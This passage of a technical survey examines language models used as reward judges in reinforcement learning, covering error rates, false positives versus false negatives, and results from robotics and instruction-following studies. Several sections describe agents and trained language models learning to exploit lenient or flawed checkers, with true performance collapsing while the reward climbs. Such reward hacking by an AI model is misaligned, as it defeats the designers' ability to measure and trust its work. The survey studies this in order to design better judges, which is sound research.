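The researchers varied the size of the region around the corner where the cheese could appear during training. With λ = 1, the mouse did better in new mazes for seven of the ten region sizes and about as well as before for the other three. The improvement was greatest at size 4. At size 1, the corner and the cheese were nearly always in the same place, so the reward model could not favour one over the other. With the largest regions, the mouse mostly learned to look for cheese without help. With λ = 0.5 and a region smaller than 4, the original reward outweighed the corrections and the mouse did no better than before.

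The method is useful only if the designer can generate new mazes but can't compute the reward in them. Otherwise it would be simpler to train the mouse in those mazes directly, which is the usual remedy.

GPT-4 was much better at judging paths than at finding them. When shown 100 paths, half of which reached the cheese, it correctly identified whether a path did so 77% of the time. It solved only 10% of the mazes itself, and all of those needed three moves or fewer.

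## How often the judgements are right

GPT-4 (2023) judged a mouse's paths, half of which reached the cheese. In a sparse-reward task, far fewer than half of an agent's states should get a bonus. When good states are rare, a model can judge nearly every state correctly and still give most of its bonuses to the wrong states.

### Mostly right, mostly undeserved

Suppose 2% of states deserve a bonus, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the states that deserve one and 5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 states, 20 deserve a bonus, and the judge approves 19 of them. It also approves 49 of the other 980. So 49 of the 68 bonuses (72%) are undeserved, even though 95% of the judgements are right. A judge that always answered "no" would be right 98% of the time but would never give a bonus.

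In general, if a share d of states deserves a bonus, f is the false-positive rate and m is the false-negative rate, the undeserved share of bonuses is

(1 − d)f / [(1 − d)f + d(1 − m)]

With both error rates at 5%, this share depends heavily on d:

| States that deserve a bonus | Bonuses that are undeserved |
|---|---|
| 2% | 72% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 50% | 5% |

The same judge is therefore least reliable early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds. With the household robot, 38% of episodes should have been approved, so only about 5% of GPT-4o-mini's (2024) approvals were wrong.

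When good states are rare, false positives matter far more than false negatives. Removing every false negative from the 2% example only lowers the share of undeserved rewards from 72% to 71%. Lowering it to 10% would require cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.2%. Precision and recall are more informative than accuracy here. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right (28% in the example), and recall is the share of deserving cases that get a "yes" (95%).

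### What accuracy a bonus needs

A bonus can still help when most bonuses are undeserved. In the example, a deserving state earns 0.95β on average and any other state earns 0.05β. The difference is

β(1 − f − m) = 0.9β

so an agent that visits both kinds of state often enough can tell them apart. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar condition for language models that learn from error-prone right-or-wrong grades. Learning goes in the right direction as long as 1 − f − m is above zero, and reverses when it is below zero.

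*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to the grades given to a model learning to program, using a single random seed. The best test score was 0.89 with both error rates at 5% and 0.87 with both at 30%. It was still 0.78 with both at 50%, which makes the grades random and means much of the score must have come from something else.

The condition assumes that errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by stating that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. A frozen judge with stored verdicts violates this assumption, because the agent receives the full β every time it visits a wrongly approved state.

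If the judge wrongly approves the same state every time, the agent does better by never finishing once β exceeds (1 − γ)R, which is 0.05 when R = 1 and γ = 0.95. Above that threshold, a single such state is enough to trap the agent, and a judge that is right about 99.9% of 10,000 states still gets ten wrong. If the judge instead answers afresh at each step and wrongly approves the state with probability f, staying there earns only fβ per step on average, so the threshold rises to (1 − γ)R/f, which is 1 for f = 0.05 and the same R and γ.

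No level of average accuracy guarantees that a plain bonus is safe, because safety depends on whether the agent can reach a wrongly approved state and stay there or keep returning to it. With potential-based shaping, accuracy affects only how fast the agent learns, and 60% accuracy was enough to help in the door-opening experiment.

Averages can also hide where the errors are. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that were too lenient but better than chance. Wrong programs did not become more common overall during training, but close to half of the reward that the tests gave in error went to programs with real bugs. These bugs were concentrated in tasks that could have been predicted.

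### Is this the best action?

*How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?* (Li and Zhong, 2025) compares models' judgements with those of an optimal policy in six environments. For binary feedback, the model sees a state and an action and answers whether that action is the best one available. A program finds the right answer, using exhaustive search in most of the environments. In other tests, models pick the better of two actions (preference) or name the best action themselves.

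They tested two ordinary language models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (2024), and two that reason at length before answering, QwQ 32B (2024) and DeepSeek R1 (2025). The first four columns of figures give accuracy for binary feedback, and the last two give R1's accuracy in the other formats.

| Environment | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | QwQ | R1 | R1, preference | R1, naming the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
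| Cliff Walking (small grid) | 61% | 73% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Door Key (small grid) | 78% | 75% | 92% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Four Rooms (larger grid) | 59% | 69% | 66% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| ALFWorld (household chores in text) | 76% | 74% | 77% | 76% | 83% | 83% |
| HierarchyCraft (gathering and crafting) | 81% | 85% | 88% | 91% | 89% | 78% |
| Robomimic (robot arm) | 47% | 50% | 51% | 46% | 56% | 0% |

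Li and Zhong conclude that binary and preference feedback are generally the easiest to give accurately, especially for models that don't reason. But guessing gets half of the preferences right, while HierarchyCraft has 201 actions in total, so naming the best action 78% of the time may be the more impressive result.

The binary figures for HierarchyCraft and ALFWorld are also weaker than they look. In HierarchyCraft, 41% of R1's "yes" answers were wrong, and it missed a third of the best actions. Its accuracy, precision and recall imply that only about 11% of the actions were best, so a judge that always answered "no" would have scored about 89%, against R1's 91%. In ALFWorld, about a quarter of the actions were best, and all four models scored within about two points of what always answering "no" would have scored. R1 approved only 15% of the best actions there. It did much better in Door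 Key, where 98% of its "yes" answers were right and it missed almost none of the best actions.

A worse judge can have higher accuracy. In Door Key, Llama 8B was slightly more accurate than Llama 70B because it rarely said "yes", but it recognized only 7% of the best actions, compared with 57% for Llama 70B and 90% for QwQ.

Preferences can also be biased towards whichever action comes first. In ALFWorld, Llama 8B was right 76% of the time when the better action came first and 23% when it came second. The published table appears to have its rows and columns swapped, and reading it that way matches both the text and the overall accuracy. For Llama 70B, the figures were 69% and 64%. Asking about each pair in both orders would expose this bias.

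These results come mainly from states that an expert policy visits, and an untrained agent visits different ones. On states from a random policy, R1's binary accuracy in HierarchyCraft was 60%, down from 91%. The random-policy results need some caution because one row gives the same four figures for two formats, which suggests a copying error. Designers should still test a judge on states from early in training, when the agent depends on it most.

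### Wording, rules and examples

In early tests, Li and Zhong asked models whether an action was "good or bad", and the models approved many actions that were reasonable but not optimal. Asking whether it was "the best action you can take" led to significantly fewer false positives. A designer who wants to reward any progress might prefer the first question, but would then have to decide how much progress is enough.

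Adding rules to the prompt made the largest difference in Cliff Walking, where the agent crosses a grid without falling off a cliff. Without them, the prompt named four moves but did not explain how each changes the agent's coordinates. The rules raised QwQ's binary accuracy from 41% to 100% and R1's from 74% to 98%, while Llama 70B stayed at 39%. In HierarchyCraft, a long list of crafting rules raised QwQ's accuracy by four points and R1's by one, and slightly lowered both Llama models' accuracy.

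Worked examples were less reliable. In Four Rooms, they raised R1's binary accuracy from 81% to 86% but lowered the other three models' accuracy by 12 to 19 points. Giving the models questions to consider first, such as which subgoals remain, changed the two reasoning models' binary accuracy by at most five points in any environment. Li and Zhong report that both techniques help reasoning models, but most of the benefit was in formats other than binary.

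Some errors came from judging actions against a different goal from the task's. In Cliff Walking, the best action is the one that shortens the route, but R1 sometimes rejected it in favour of staying far from the cliff. A sentence in the prompt could clarify the goal.

Accuracy also depends on how the caption presents the state. When Li and Zhong rotated the Door Key map so that the agent always faced up, R1's binary accuracy fell from 100% to 76%, although the map showed the same room.

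### Text or images

For Door Key, judgements were more accurate with text than with images. The best image result was 77%, from OpenAI's o4-mini (2025). Qwen 2.5 VL 72B (2025) scored 64% with images, while the similarly sized Llama 70B scored 75% with text. The weaker image models often misread which way the agent was facing or where the walls were.

For the robot arm, by contrast, images worked better than text, at least for preferences. Qwen 2.5 VL 72B picked the better of two movements 82% of the time from an image, while no model exceeded 67% from a list of coordinates. But on the binary question, the same model was right only 4% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so either it had a strong bias towards the wrong answer or the program rejected most of its replies as malformed. Adding a history of earlier steps raised the figure to 62%. The "best" movements were only approximate,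 because Li and Zhong counted any movement close enough to a trained policy's choice as best.

### Scoring progress from descriptions

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested graded scores instead of yes-or-no answers. At each step, a judge read the goal and the agent's history and scored progress from 0 to 1. The tests used 2,454 runs in five text environments, including household chores, science experiments and online shopping. For successful runs, true progress was defined as rising evenly from 0 to 1, which assumes that every step of an expert's solution is equally valuable.

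Their error measure depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and true progress:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

D is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none and 1 for a perfect negative correlation.

| Method | Average error D |
|---|---|
| Naive baseline that rises with time | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-14B (2025) without reasoning | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-14B with reasoning | 0.349 |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) with reasoning | 0.322 |
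| Structured description, written by gpt-oss-20b | 0.297 |

Reasoning helped Qwen3 in all five environments, and most in the science experiments, where the error fell from 0.542 to 0.371.

For the structured description, the language model lists the objects in the current state and in the goal, along with attributes such as a mug's location and temperature. A smaller model then scores how similar the two lists are. If the goal is a hot mug in the cabinet and the mug is hot but still on the counter, one of two attributes matches, so the score is about a half.

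Listing attributes separately was important. Comparing the goal with the raw text of each observation gave an error of 0.57. Using a summary of the state instead reduced the error to 0.43, and using a list of objects without separate attributes reduced it to 0.35. In such a list, a mug's colour can obscure that it has moved.

Overall, using the structured description gave an 8% lower error than the best plain judge. But the plain gpt-oss judge did better in two of the five environments, a block-stacking puzzle (an error of 0.363 against 0.427) and a text adventure (0.115 against 0.201). Shen and colleagues suggest that such tasks resemble checklists, which a reasoning model can follow without help.

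A small reward model trained on all five environments did slightly better than either, at 0.282. When Shen and colleagues trained it on only one environment, its error in the other four rose by 138% on average. Frozen language models avoid this problem because they don't need training data from the task.

### Scores, comparisons and code

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared reward formats by training agents on them, without any environment reward. They tried four:

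- a direct score from 0 to 5 for the current observation;
- preferences between two observations, from which a network learned a score;
- code that computes the reward;
- the similarity between an observation and a description of the goal.

The judgements came from Llama 3 (2024) for text and PaliGemma (2024) for images. The tasks were difficult web forms and games, the word puzzle Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm. Each result is based on ten runs.

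Preferences were the only format that worked in all four domains. Direct scores did nearly as well on the short web tasks but much worse in NetHack. Similarity did worst overall. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question put to the judge, because preferences were used to train a network, which can average out errors, while direct scores reached the agent unfiltered. In ONI, where binary labels were also used to train a network, ranking had no significant advantage over them.

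For the robot arm, the "preference" prompt was actually two separate yes-or-no questions, one per image, about whether the image satisfied the task. Agents trained this way succeeded 72% of the time. Code written by GPT-4o (2024) achieved 79% when the prompt included an expert demonstration, but 0% without one.

Klissarov and colleagues changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle. With the usual prompt, Llama's preferences then correlated very poorly with the value of each position. Adding hints about the new meanings to the prompt restored the correlation to its earlier level. A model that knows a game's usual rules can therefore misjudge positions when the rules change, unless the prompt describes the change.

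### Judging robots in 2026

Newer measurements come mostly from robotics, where the model judges whether an attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash (2025), scored 77%, so its false-positive and false-negative rates added up to 46%. Gemma 4 31B (2026) scored 75% and GPT-4o 69%.

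The models did best when they could see which object had moved and worst when success depended on contact, as in judging whether a peg was fully inserted. None exceeded 60% on precise assembly. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised Gemini's score by 2.3 points.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read a sample of Gemma's reasoning and found that it tended to judge doubtful cases as successes. In one video, the robot dropped an apple before reaching a bowl, but Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. Gemma's reasoning was longer on average when its answer was wrong.

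Accuracy can be misleading when most of the attempts in a test have the same outcome. RoboFAC-7B (2025), a model trained to detect robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures, so calling every attempt a failure would have scored almost as well. In another test, with 30 failures and 30 successes, it labelled all the failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the successes as failures.

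Even for the newest models, high accuracy on one robot may not carry over to others. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 (all 2026) four frames from each attempt. Their balanced accuracy was 92–93% for one type of low-cost arm but 74–79% across a collection of robots and scenes from other laboratories. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on more than 50,000 episodes raised its score on the low-cost arm from 88% to 95% but lowered its score on the collection from 79% to 78%. Some recordings are hard even for people to judge, and a human labeller found 65 of 200 public ones too unclear to label.

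Graded scores from token probabilities can separate successes from failures well. In further tests of TOPReward, Chen and colleagues scored 279 robot attempts with several prompts and combined the scores. With Qwen3-VL-32B (2025), a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time. This figure measures how well the scores rank attempts, not how often a yes-or-no judgement is right.

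Written scores can be too high or too low. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of both from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (2025), a model built for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 when a toy monkey was still hanging above the towel it should have been placed on, and 2 out of 5 when the robot had successfully opened a drawer.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found a related mistake in language-model judges of text-based agents that announce success when they have failed. The judges appeared to rely on the agents' confident closing statements instead of checking what had changed. If a caption includes the agent's own account, training may therefore reward the agent for sounding as if it has finished the task.

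## Instruction following: how false positives slow or misdirect training

Judges often approve attempts that are only partly right, such as when the toy monkey was still hanging above its towel. In two papers, overlapping groups of researchers trained agents on rewards with this kind of error. Many of these agents learned more slowly than agents with no language-based reward, and some never learned the task.

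In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) study language reward shaping, in which a model gives the agent a bonus for following written instructions. They argue that the method's apparent success is brittle, and that earlier studies found gains because they compared it with weak learning algorithms. Their model is a classifier trained for one game, not a frozen language model that answers a prompt, so its error rate is a poor guide to a current judge's. But in most of their experiments, they replace the model with a program that has known flaws, and those results are relevant to any source of bonuses.

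### Credit for part of an instruction

An instruction constrains the agent's actions, the states it passes through and the order of events. For example, "Cut down the tree" requires both cutting and a tree. A bonus for meeting only some of these constraints rewards a larger set of behaviours, many of which don't lead to the goal. Trained models tend to give such bonuses because they score similar inputs similarly, and a single score doesn't identify which constraint the agent missed.

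The experiments used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of ladders, ropes and enemies that rarely gives rewards. The instructions came from game forums. In room A2, they tell the player to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, jump over a skull, grab a key and go back to a door on the left. The simulated judge compared the agent's path with these instructions under one of three rules:

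- **perfect**: a reward of 1 for each instruction completed in the right order;
- **partial**: the same, plus 0.5 for a partial match;
- **any order**: rewards for later instructions even if the agent has skipped earlier ones.

The agent learned with PPO, a standard algorithm, and received a novelty bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. The instruction bonus had the same weight as the goal reward. Each cell in the table gives the share of training episodes that the agent won, then the share of ten training runs in which it reached the goal at least once. Training stopped after 1,500 wins, so a win share of 0.5 means the agent needed about 3,000 episodes.

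| Bonuses added to PPO | Room A1 | Room A2 | Room B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.20 / 100% | 0.63 / 100% | 0.82 / 100% |
| Novelty, perfect judge | 0.43 / 100% | 0.57 / 100% | 0.82 / 100% |
| Novelty, partial matches | 0.23 / 50% | 0.17 / 70% | 0.16 / 100% |
| Novelty, any order | 0.15 / 50% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% |
| Novelty, trained classifier | 0.17 / 40% | 0 / 0% | 0.03 / 10% |

With the any-order rule, the agent in room A2 kept heading for the door, which was close to the starting point but came last in the instructions. The door was locked, and the agent never fetched the key.

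The flawed rules did this damage even though the best policy stayed the same. Huang and colleagues designed the rewards so that completing every instruction always earned the most, so an agent with unlimited time should still learn the task. Many agents did not learn it within 20 million frames. A guarantee that the best policy is unchanged, such as the one for potential-based shaping, does not rule out this kind of failure.

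### What a stronger baseline changes

PPO without any bonus failed in all three rooms. In room A2, adding only the perfect judge's bonus raised the share of successful runs from 0% to 100%, with a winning share of 0.29. PPO with only the novelty bonus also succeeded in every run, with a winning share of 0.63, and adding the perfect judge's bonus lowered that share to 0.57. A study that compared only PPO with and without the judge's bonus would have shown a large gain from language rewards and missed that the novelty bonus alone did better.

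The perfect judge slowed the agent because the instructions described only one solution, using the ladder, while agents with the novelty bonus alone found that they could jump straight to the rope. The perfect judge doubled the winning share in room A1, where the player has to wait for laser gates to switch off, and made no difference in room B3.

These results support the objection to weak baselines, though they come from one game. They also show that correct verdicts can help a strong agent in some rooms, but the trained classifier didn't help in any.

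Skipping intermediate steps in the instructions did not slow training significantly, but leaving out the actions, so that the instructions named only places to reach, made training longer and the results more variable. This suggests that a few complete subgoals may be more useful in a prompt than a long list of vague ones.

### The argument for slower learning

The paper also gives a theoretical argument. Suppose a share p of episodes follow a route that reaches the goal, with an average return of A. Another share q follow a route that partly matches the instructions but never reaches the goal, with an average return of B. All other episodes return nothing. The average return is then

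pA + qB = p(A − B) + (p + q)B

Huang and colleagues interpret the first term on the right as a push towards the goal and the second as a push away from it. A larger reward for partial matches raises B, which shrinks the first term and increases the second.

This proof is incomplete. Both terms multiply the same gradient, the change that makes the chosen action more likely, so splitting the sum in two doesn't show that the direction of learning changes. The paper also treats p + q as a constant, although it changes as the agent learns.

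It is still reasonable to expect frequent rewards for partial matches to outweigh a rare reward for success. Suppose that, out of 100 episodes, 1 reaches the goal and returns 1, while 50 partly match the instruction and return 0.5 each. The partial matches contribute a total reward of 25, and the success contributes 1. An algorithm that strengthens actions according to the returns that follow will therefore mostly teach the agent to match instructions partly early in training. The agent can still learn to prefer the full solution, but only from the rare episodes that contain it.

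### Missed rewards and undeserved ones

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the study to two more environments: Crafter, a survival game, and a Minigrid task in which the agent must touch objects in a given order. Their reward is the similarity between an instruction and the agent's recent behaviour, as measured by CLIP or a video version of it. They fine-tuned these models on examples from each environment, so this is again a trained reward function, and it scores similarity rather than answering a question.

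The similarity scores did not reflect differences that a person would notice at once. They stayed high when the researchers played a recording backwards, put "do not" in front of an instruction, swapped the order of two tasks or removed one of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

To compare the two kinds of error, the researchers simulated a judge with access to the game's internal state. One version produced false negatives by withholding the reward for a given percentage of true subgoals. The other produced false positives by adding a single reward of 0.1, a tenth of the usual amount, to the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false positives reduced the final score more.

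However, the same error rate can add more reward than it removes. In a game with 20 subgoals and 2,000 other states, a 5% error rate removes one reward of 1 but adds a hundred rewards of 0.1, or 10 in total. This imbalance is realistic because irrelevant states usually far outnumber useful ones. But the test doesn't show that an undeserved reward does more harm than a missed reward of the same size.

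A second comparison avoids this problem. An agent without a judge misses every bonus the judge would have given, so it is an extreme case of false negatives. Averaged over the three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with only the novelty bonus had a winning share of 0.55, against 0.18 with rewards for partial matches. Missing all of the judge's bonuses was therefore less harmful than receiving many undeserved ones. The follow-up reports the same figures as the 2023 paper, so it isn't an independent replication.

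### Why the agent gets stuck

To see how the two errors differ, suppose that in 1,000 episodes an untrained agent reaches the goal once, picks up a useful key 50 times and walks into a dead end 200 times. Entering the dead end stops the episode. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and an accurate judge would add 0.1 for picking up the key and no other reward.

If the judge misses the key, the agent receives only the environment reward of 1 once every 1,000 episodes. It learns slowly, but nothing draws it to the wrong place.

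Suppose the judge approves both the key and the dead end. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent collects a total reward of 20 from dead ends, 5 from keys and 1 from the goal, so training makes it walk into the dead end more often. Once it does so in 90% of episodes, only 10% are left for everything else, down from 80%. If the goal keeps its share of those, the agent reaches it only once in 8,000 episodes, so the experience that could correct the false positive becomes eight times rarer.

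The asymmetry between false positives and false negatives depends on how the program uses the verdict. It assumes that a "no" adds 0 to the reward. If a "no" subtracts a penalty β, a false negative punishes the agent for picking up the key. If the verdict is the whole reward, as in the negotiation games, a false negative leaves the agent with no reward to learn from. Potential-based shaping would cancel the dead end's bonus.

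Huang and colleagues support the asymmetry with a bound on how far a shaped agent can fall short of the best policy. The bound treats the bonus as an estimate of each state's value, and includes underestimates along the best route and overestimates along the agent's own route. The agent tends to go where the estimates are high, so errors can build up, as in the example.

False negatives can also break the bound, although the paper says that only false positives do. The bound requires the estimate for a state to be no higher than what the agent can expect from the estimates one step ahead. If the judge correctly gives a high value to holding the key but then misses the opened door, the estimate falls from high to zero, and this condition fails without any false positive. The theory explains how overestimates can reinforce themselves, but it doesn't prove that they are always worse than underestimates.

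### One reward per instruction

The proposed remedy, called BiMI, accepts more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives. It has two parts.

The first replaces the continuous score with a binary one. The earlier systems kept paying for similarity until the total for an instruction reached a cap of 2, then moved on to the next instruction, whether or not the agent had finished. BiMI pays 1 once, when the similarity passes a threshold, and then moves on. The researchers describe a threshold that about 90% of correct examples pass. (Their published algorithm takes the 90th percentile of the correct examples' scores, which only about 10% would pass. The models recognized at least 94% of correct examples in tests, so the experiments probably used the intended threshold.)

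The second part reduces the reward for instructions that the model approves too often. If p is an instruction's share of all approvals in the previous round of training, the reward is

r = max(y − p, 0)

where y is the binary verdict. An instruction that accounts for 60% of approvals then earns 0.4, and one that accounts for 5% earns 0.95. The idea is that a signal which appears wherever the agent goes carries little information. But the formula measures only frequency. With a single instruction, p would be 1 and the reward would always be 0.

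The table shows average scores for the model that sees one frame at a time. The scores combine success rates on the subtasks, and the scales differ between environments.

| Bonus | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Binary | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
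| Binary with frequency penalty (BiMI) | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The plain similarity bonus was worse than no bonus in all three environments. In Minigrid, it also cancelled the whole benefit of the novelty bonus. The score with both bonuses was 17.3, below the 24.9 with neither.

Making the reward binary more than doubled the Minigrid score but had little effect in Montezuma's Revenge. Across all three environments and both models, it raised scores by 36.5% on average. Minigrid, whose abstract shapes look nothing like the photographs CLIP learned from, contributed the most to that average. The binary reward also combines two changes, a stricter threshold and a one-time reward, so we can't tell which mattered more.

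The frequency penalty helped further in Montezuma's Revenge and Minigrid but hurt in Crafter, where the agent has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive and the penalty lowered the reward for doing so. The division by N³ in NetHack has the same weakness.

### Do gains survive a stronger baseline?

Researchers who report benefits from language rewards could reply that a well-designed bonus still helps a strong agent if the bonus is capped or fades. The last row of the table is a good test of this because it reports results for a capped bonus added to an agent that already explores well.

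In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI combined with novelty scored 53% higher than novelty alone, and 60% higher with the model that sees short videos. In Minigrid, the gains were 4% and 1%, which is within the variation between runs. In Crafter, the combination scored 44% and 34% lower than novelty alone. The reply therefore holds in one of the three environments.

Crafter may be an unfair test of the reward model. The researchers gave the agent a fixed list of instructions that led to a diamond, with no advice on handling zombie attacks. They found that the list itself hindered the agent, so even a reward model that judged every instruction correctly might have lowered the agent's score.

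The positive studies described earlier rarely test against an agent with strong exploration. Chu and colleagues did not, nor did *LaGEA*, which uses a fading bonus, and the DoorKey experiment was too small to be conclusive. The NetHack studies have better controls, but a simple word-similarity bonus performed nearly as well as ONI. That is stronger evidence for the value of choosing which events to reward than for the value of a language model's judgement.

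Caps and fading also solve different problems. A cap limits the reward the agent can get from one mistake, but it doesn't stop many small mistakes from adding up, as the rewards of 0.1 did. Fading eventually removes the bonus, so the agent finishes training on the original task. Huang and colleagues note that this is how the method behind their bound recovers the right objective. But an agent that has learned to walk into a dead end in 90% of episodes may not recover when the bonus disappears, because it still needs to find the goal and now does so less often than when it started.

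### A stricter prompt that misses successes

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on prompted judges in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a frozen vision-language model, to decide whether a simulated robot arm had completed its task. The verdict at the end of each episode was the only reward, so this isn't shaping in the strict sense.

With the standard task description as the prompt, the model often signalled success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the object it was supposed to place. In five training runs on a task of fitting a nut onto a peg, agents learned to collect more and more rewards for these false positives without ever completing the task.

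The researchers then improved the prompt automatically, using three recorded demonstrations. They cut each recording off at every possible point, which gave many clips of unfinished attempts and a few of finished ones. A second model saw the judge's mistakes and proposed a new prompt, which the program kept if it raised

(share of failures rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes approved)

The small weight makes this an extremely strict standard. A prompt that makes the model always answer "no" scores 1.00, the same as one that makes it approve every success and reject 99% of failures. The search sometimes got stuck on prompts that made the model reject everything, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

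The best prompts described what the objects looked like, stated conditions that the model could check in the image, and listed signs of failure. Some of these prompts contained false descriptions, such as calling a blue stick red, apparently because the model identified it as red.

For picking up a can and placing it, the two prompts led to very different mistakes on the demonstration clips:

| Prompt | Failures approved | Successes missed |
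|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 0% |
| Improved | 0% | 31.2% |

Agents trained with the improved prompt did clearly better, although that prompt made the judge miss almost a third of successes. If errors were random, the original prompt should have had a slight advantage, because the difference in average reward between success and failure, 1 − f − m, is 0.74 for the original prompt and 0.69 for the improved one. The original prompt did worse because the robot could learn to produce the situations that the judge wrongly approved.

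The researchers measured the error rates on the same demonstrations they used to choose the prompt, so the judge probably made some false positives on the robot's own attempts. The training results are more reliable. On four other simulated tasks, the improved prompts raised success by up to 40%, over ten runs each. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, success after 100 episodes was about 20% higher than with the original prompt and close to the level achieved with a hand-made success check.

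This fills the main gap in the two papers on instruction following. A prompted judge can also give credit for unfinished work, and an agent can learn to exploit this error. But the designer can reduce the problem by rewriting the prompt, without training a new model.

### Training for longer against a fixed judge

Most of the newer evidence comes from language models trained on the verdicts of automatic checkers. Unlike most of the agents described so far, these models start with many skills, but they respond similarly to the checkers' errors.

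In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added flaws to a checker for arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. False negatives that followed a pattern had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid whatever triggered them. False positives that the model could learn to trigger stopped progress early in some cases and caused performance to collapse in others.

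One flawed checker accepted answers close to the correct one, much as a partial-match reward would. By about step 50, it was approving nearly all of the model's wrong answers. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, which left the model with little to learn from. The initial error rate did not predict the outcome, since a checker that made few mistakes at first could lead to collapse while one that made more led only to a plateau.

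*Checking the Checkers* reaches the same conclusion after reviewing 58 studies, and warns that tests on a fixed set of answers may understate how many exploitable mistakes a model will find during training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), 150 training steps with an exact checker raised the true score from 0.73 to 0.87. With an over-lenient checker, the true score fell to 0.67 while the checker's score reached 0.94, so a designer who watched only the checker's score would have thought training was going well.

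A better judge can delay or reduce the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models for long periods against fixed judges. Models trained against judges that did not reason before answering ended up with high rewards but poor scores from a stronger judge. When the judges did reason first, the stronger judge's scores rose too, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. But the stronger judge was also a language model, so the trained models may have found weaknesses that both judges share.

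False negatives also do harm. *TinyV* (2025) corrected cases where a checker had rejected right answers to mathematics problems, which sped up training and improved final performance. The asymmetry is also much weaker when errors are random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports a best score of 0.88 with 50% false positives and 5% false negatives, and 0.90 with the two rates swapped. When the lower rate was 15% instead of 5%, the score was higher with more false positives (0.89) than with more false negatives (0.86). The paper concludes that its results establish no general preference. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that some reward errors are harmless and a few help.

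The average over several runs can also hide serious failures. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) trained agents against a frozen reward model, with ten runs per environment. In one run, the agent exploited the model's errors so heavily that the predicted return rose far above anything achievable, while its true performance collapsed. The average barely moved because the other nine runs did not fail this way. If a failure occurs in 10% of runs, a three-run experiment will miss it 73% of the time.
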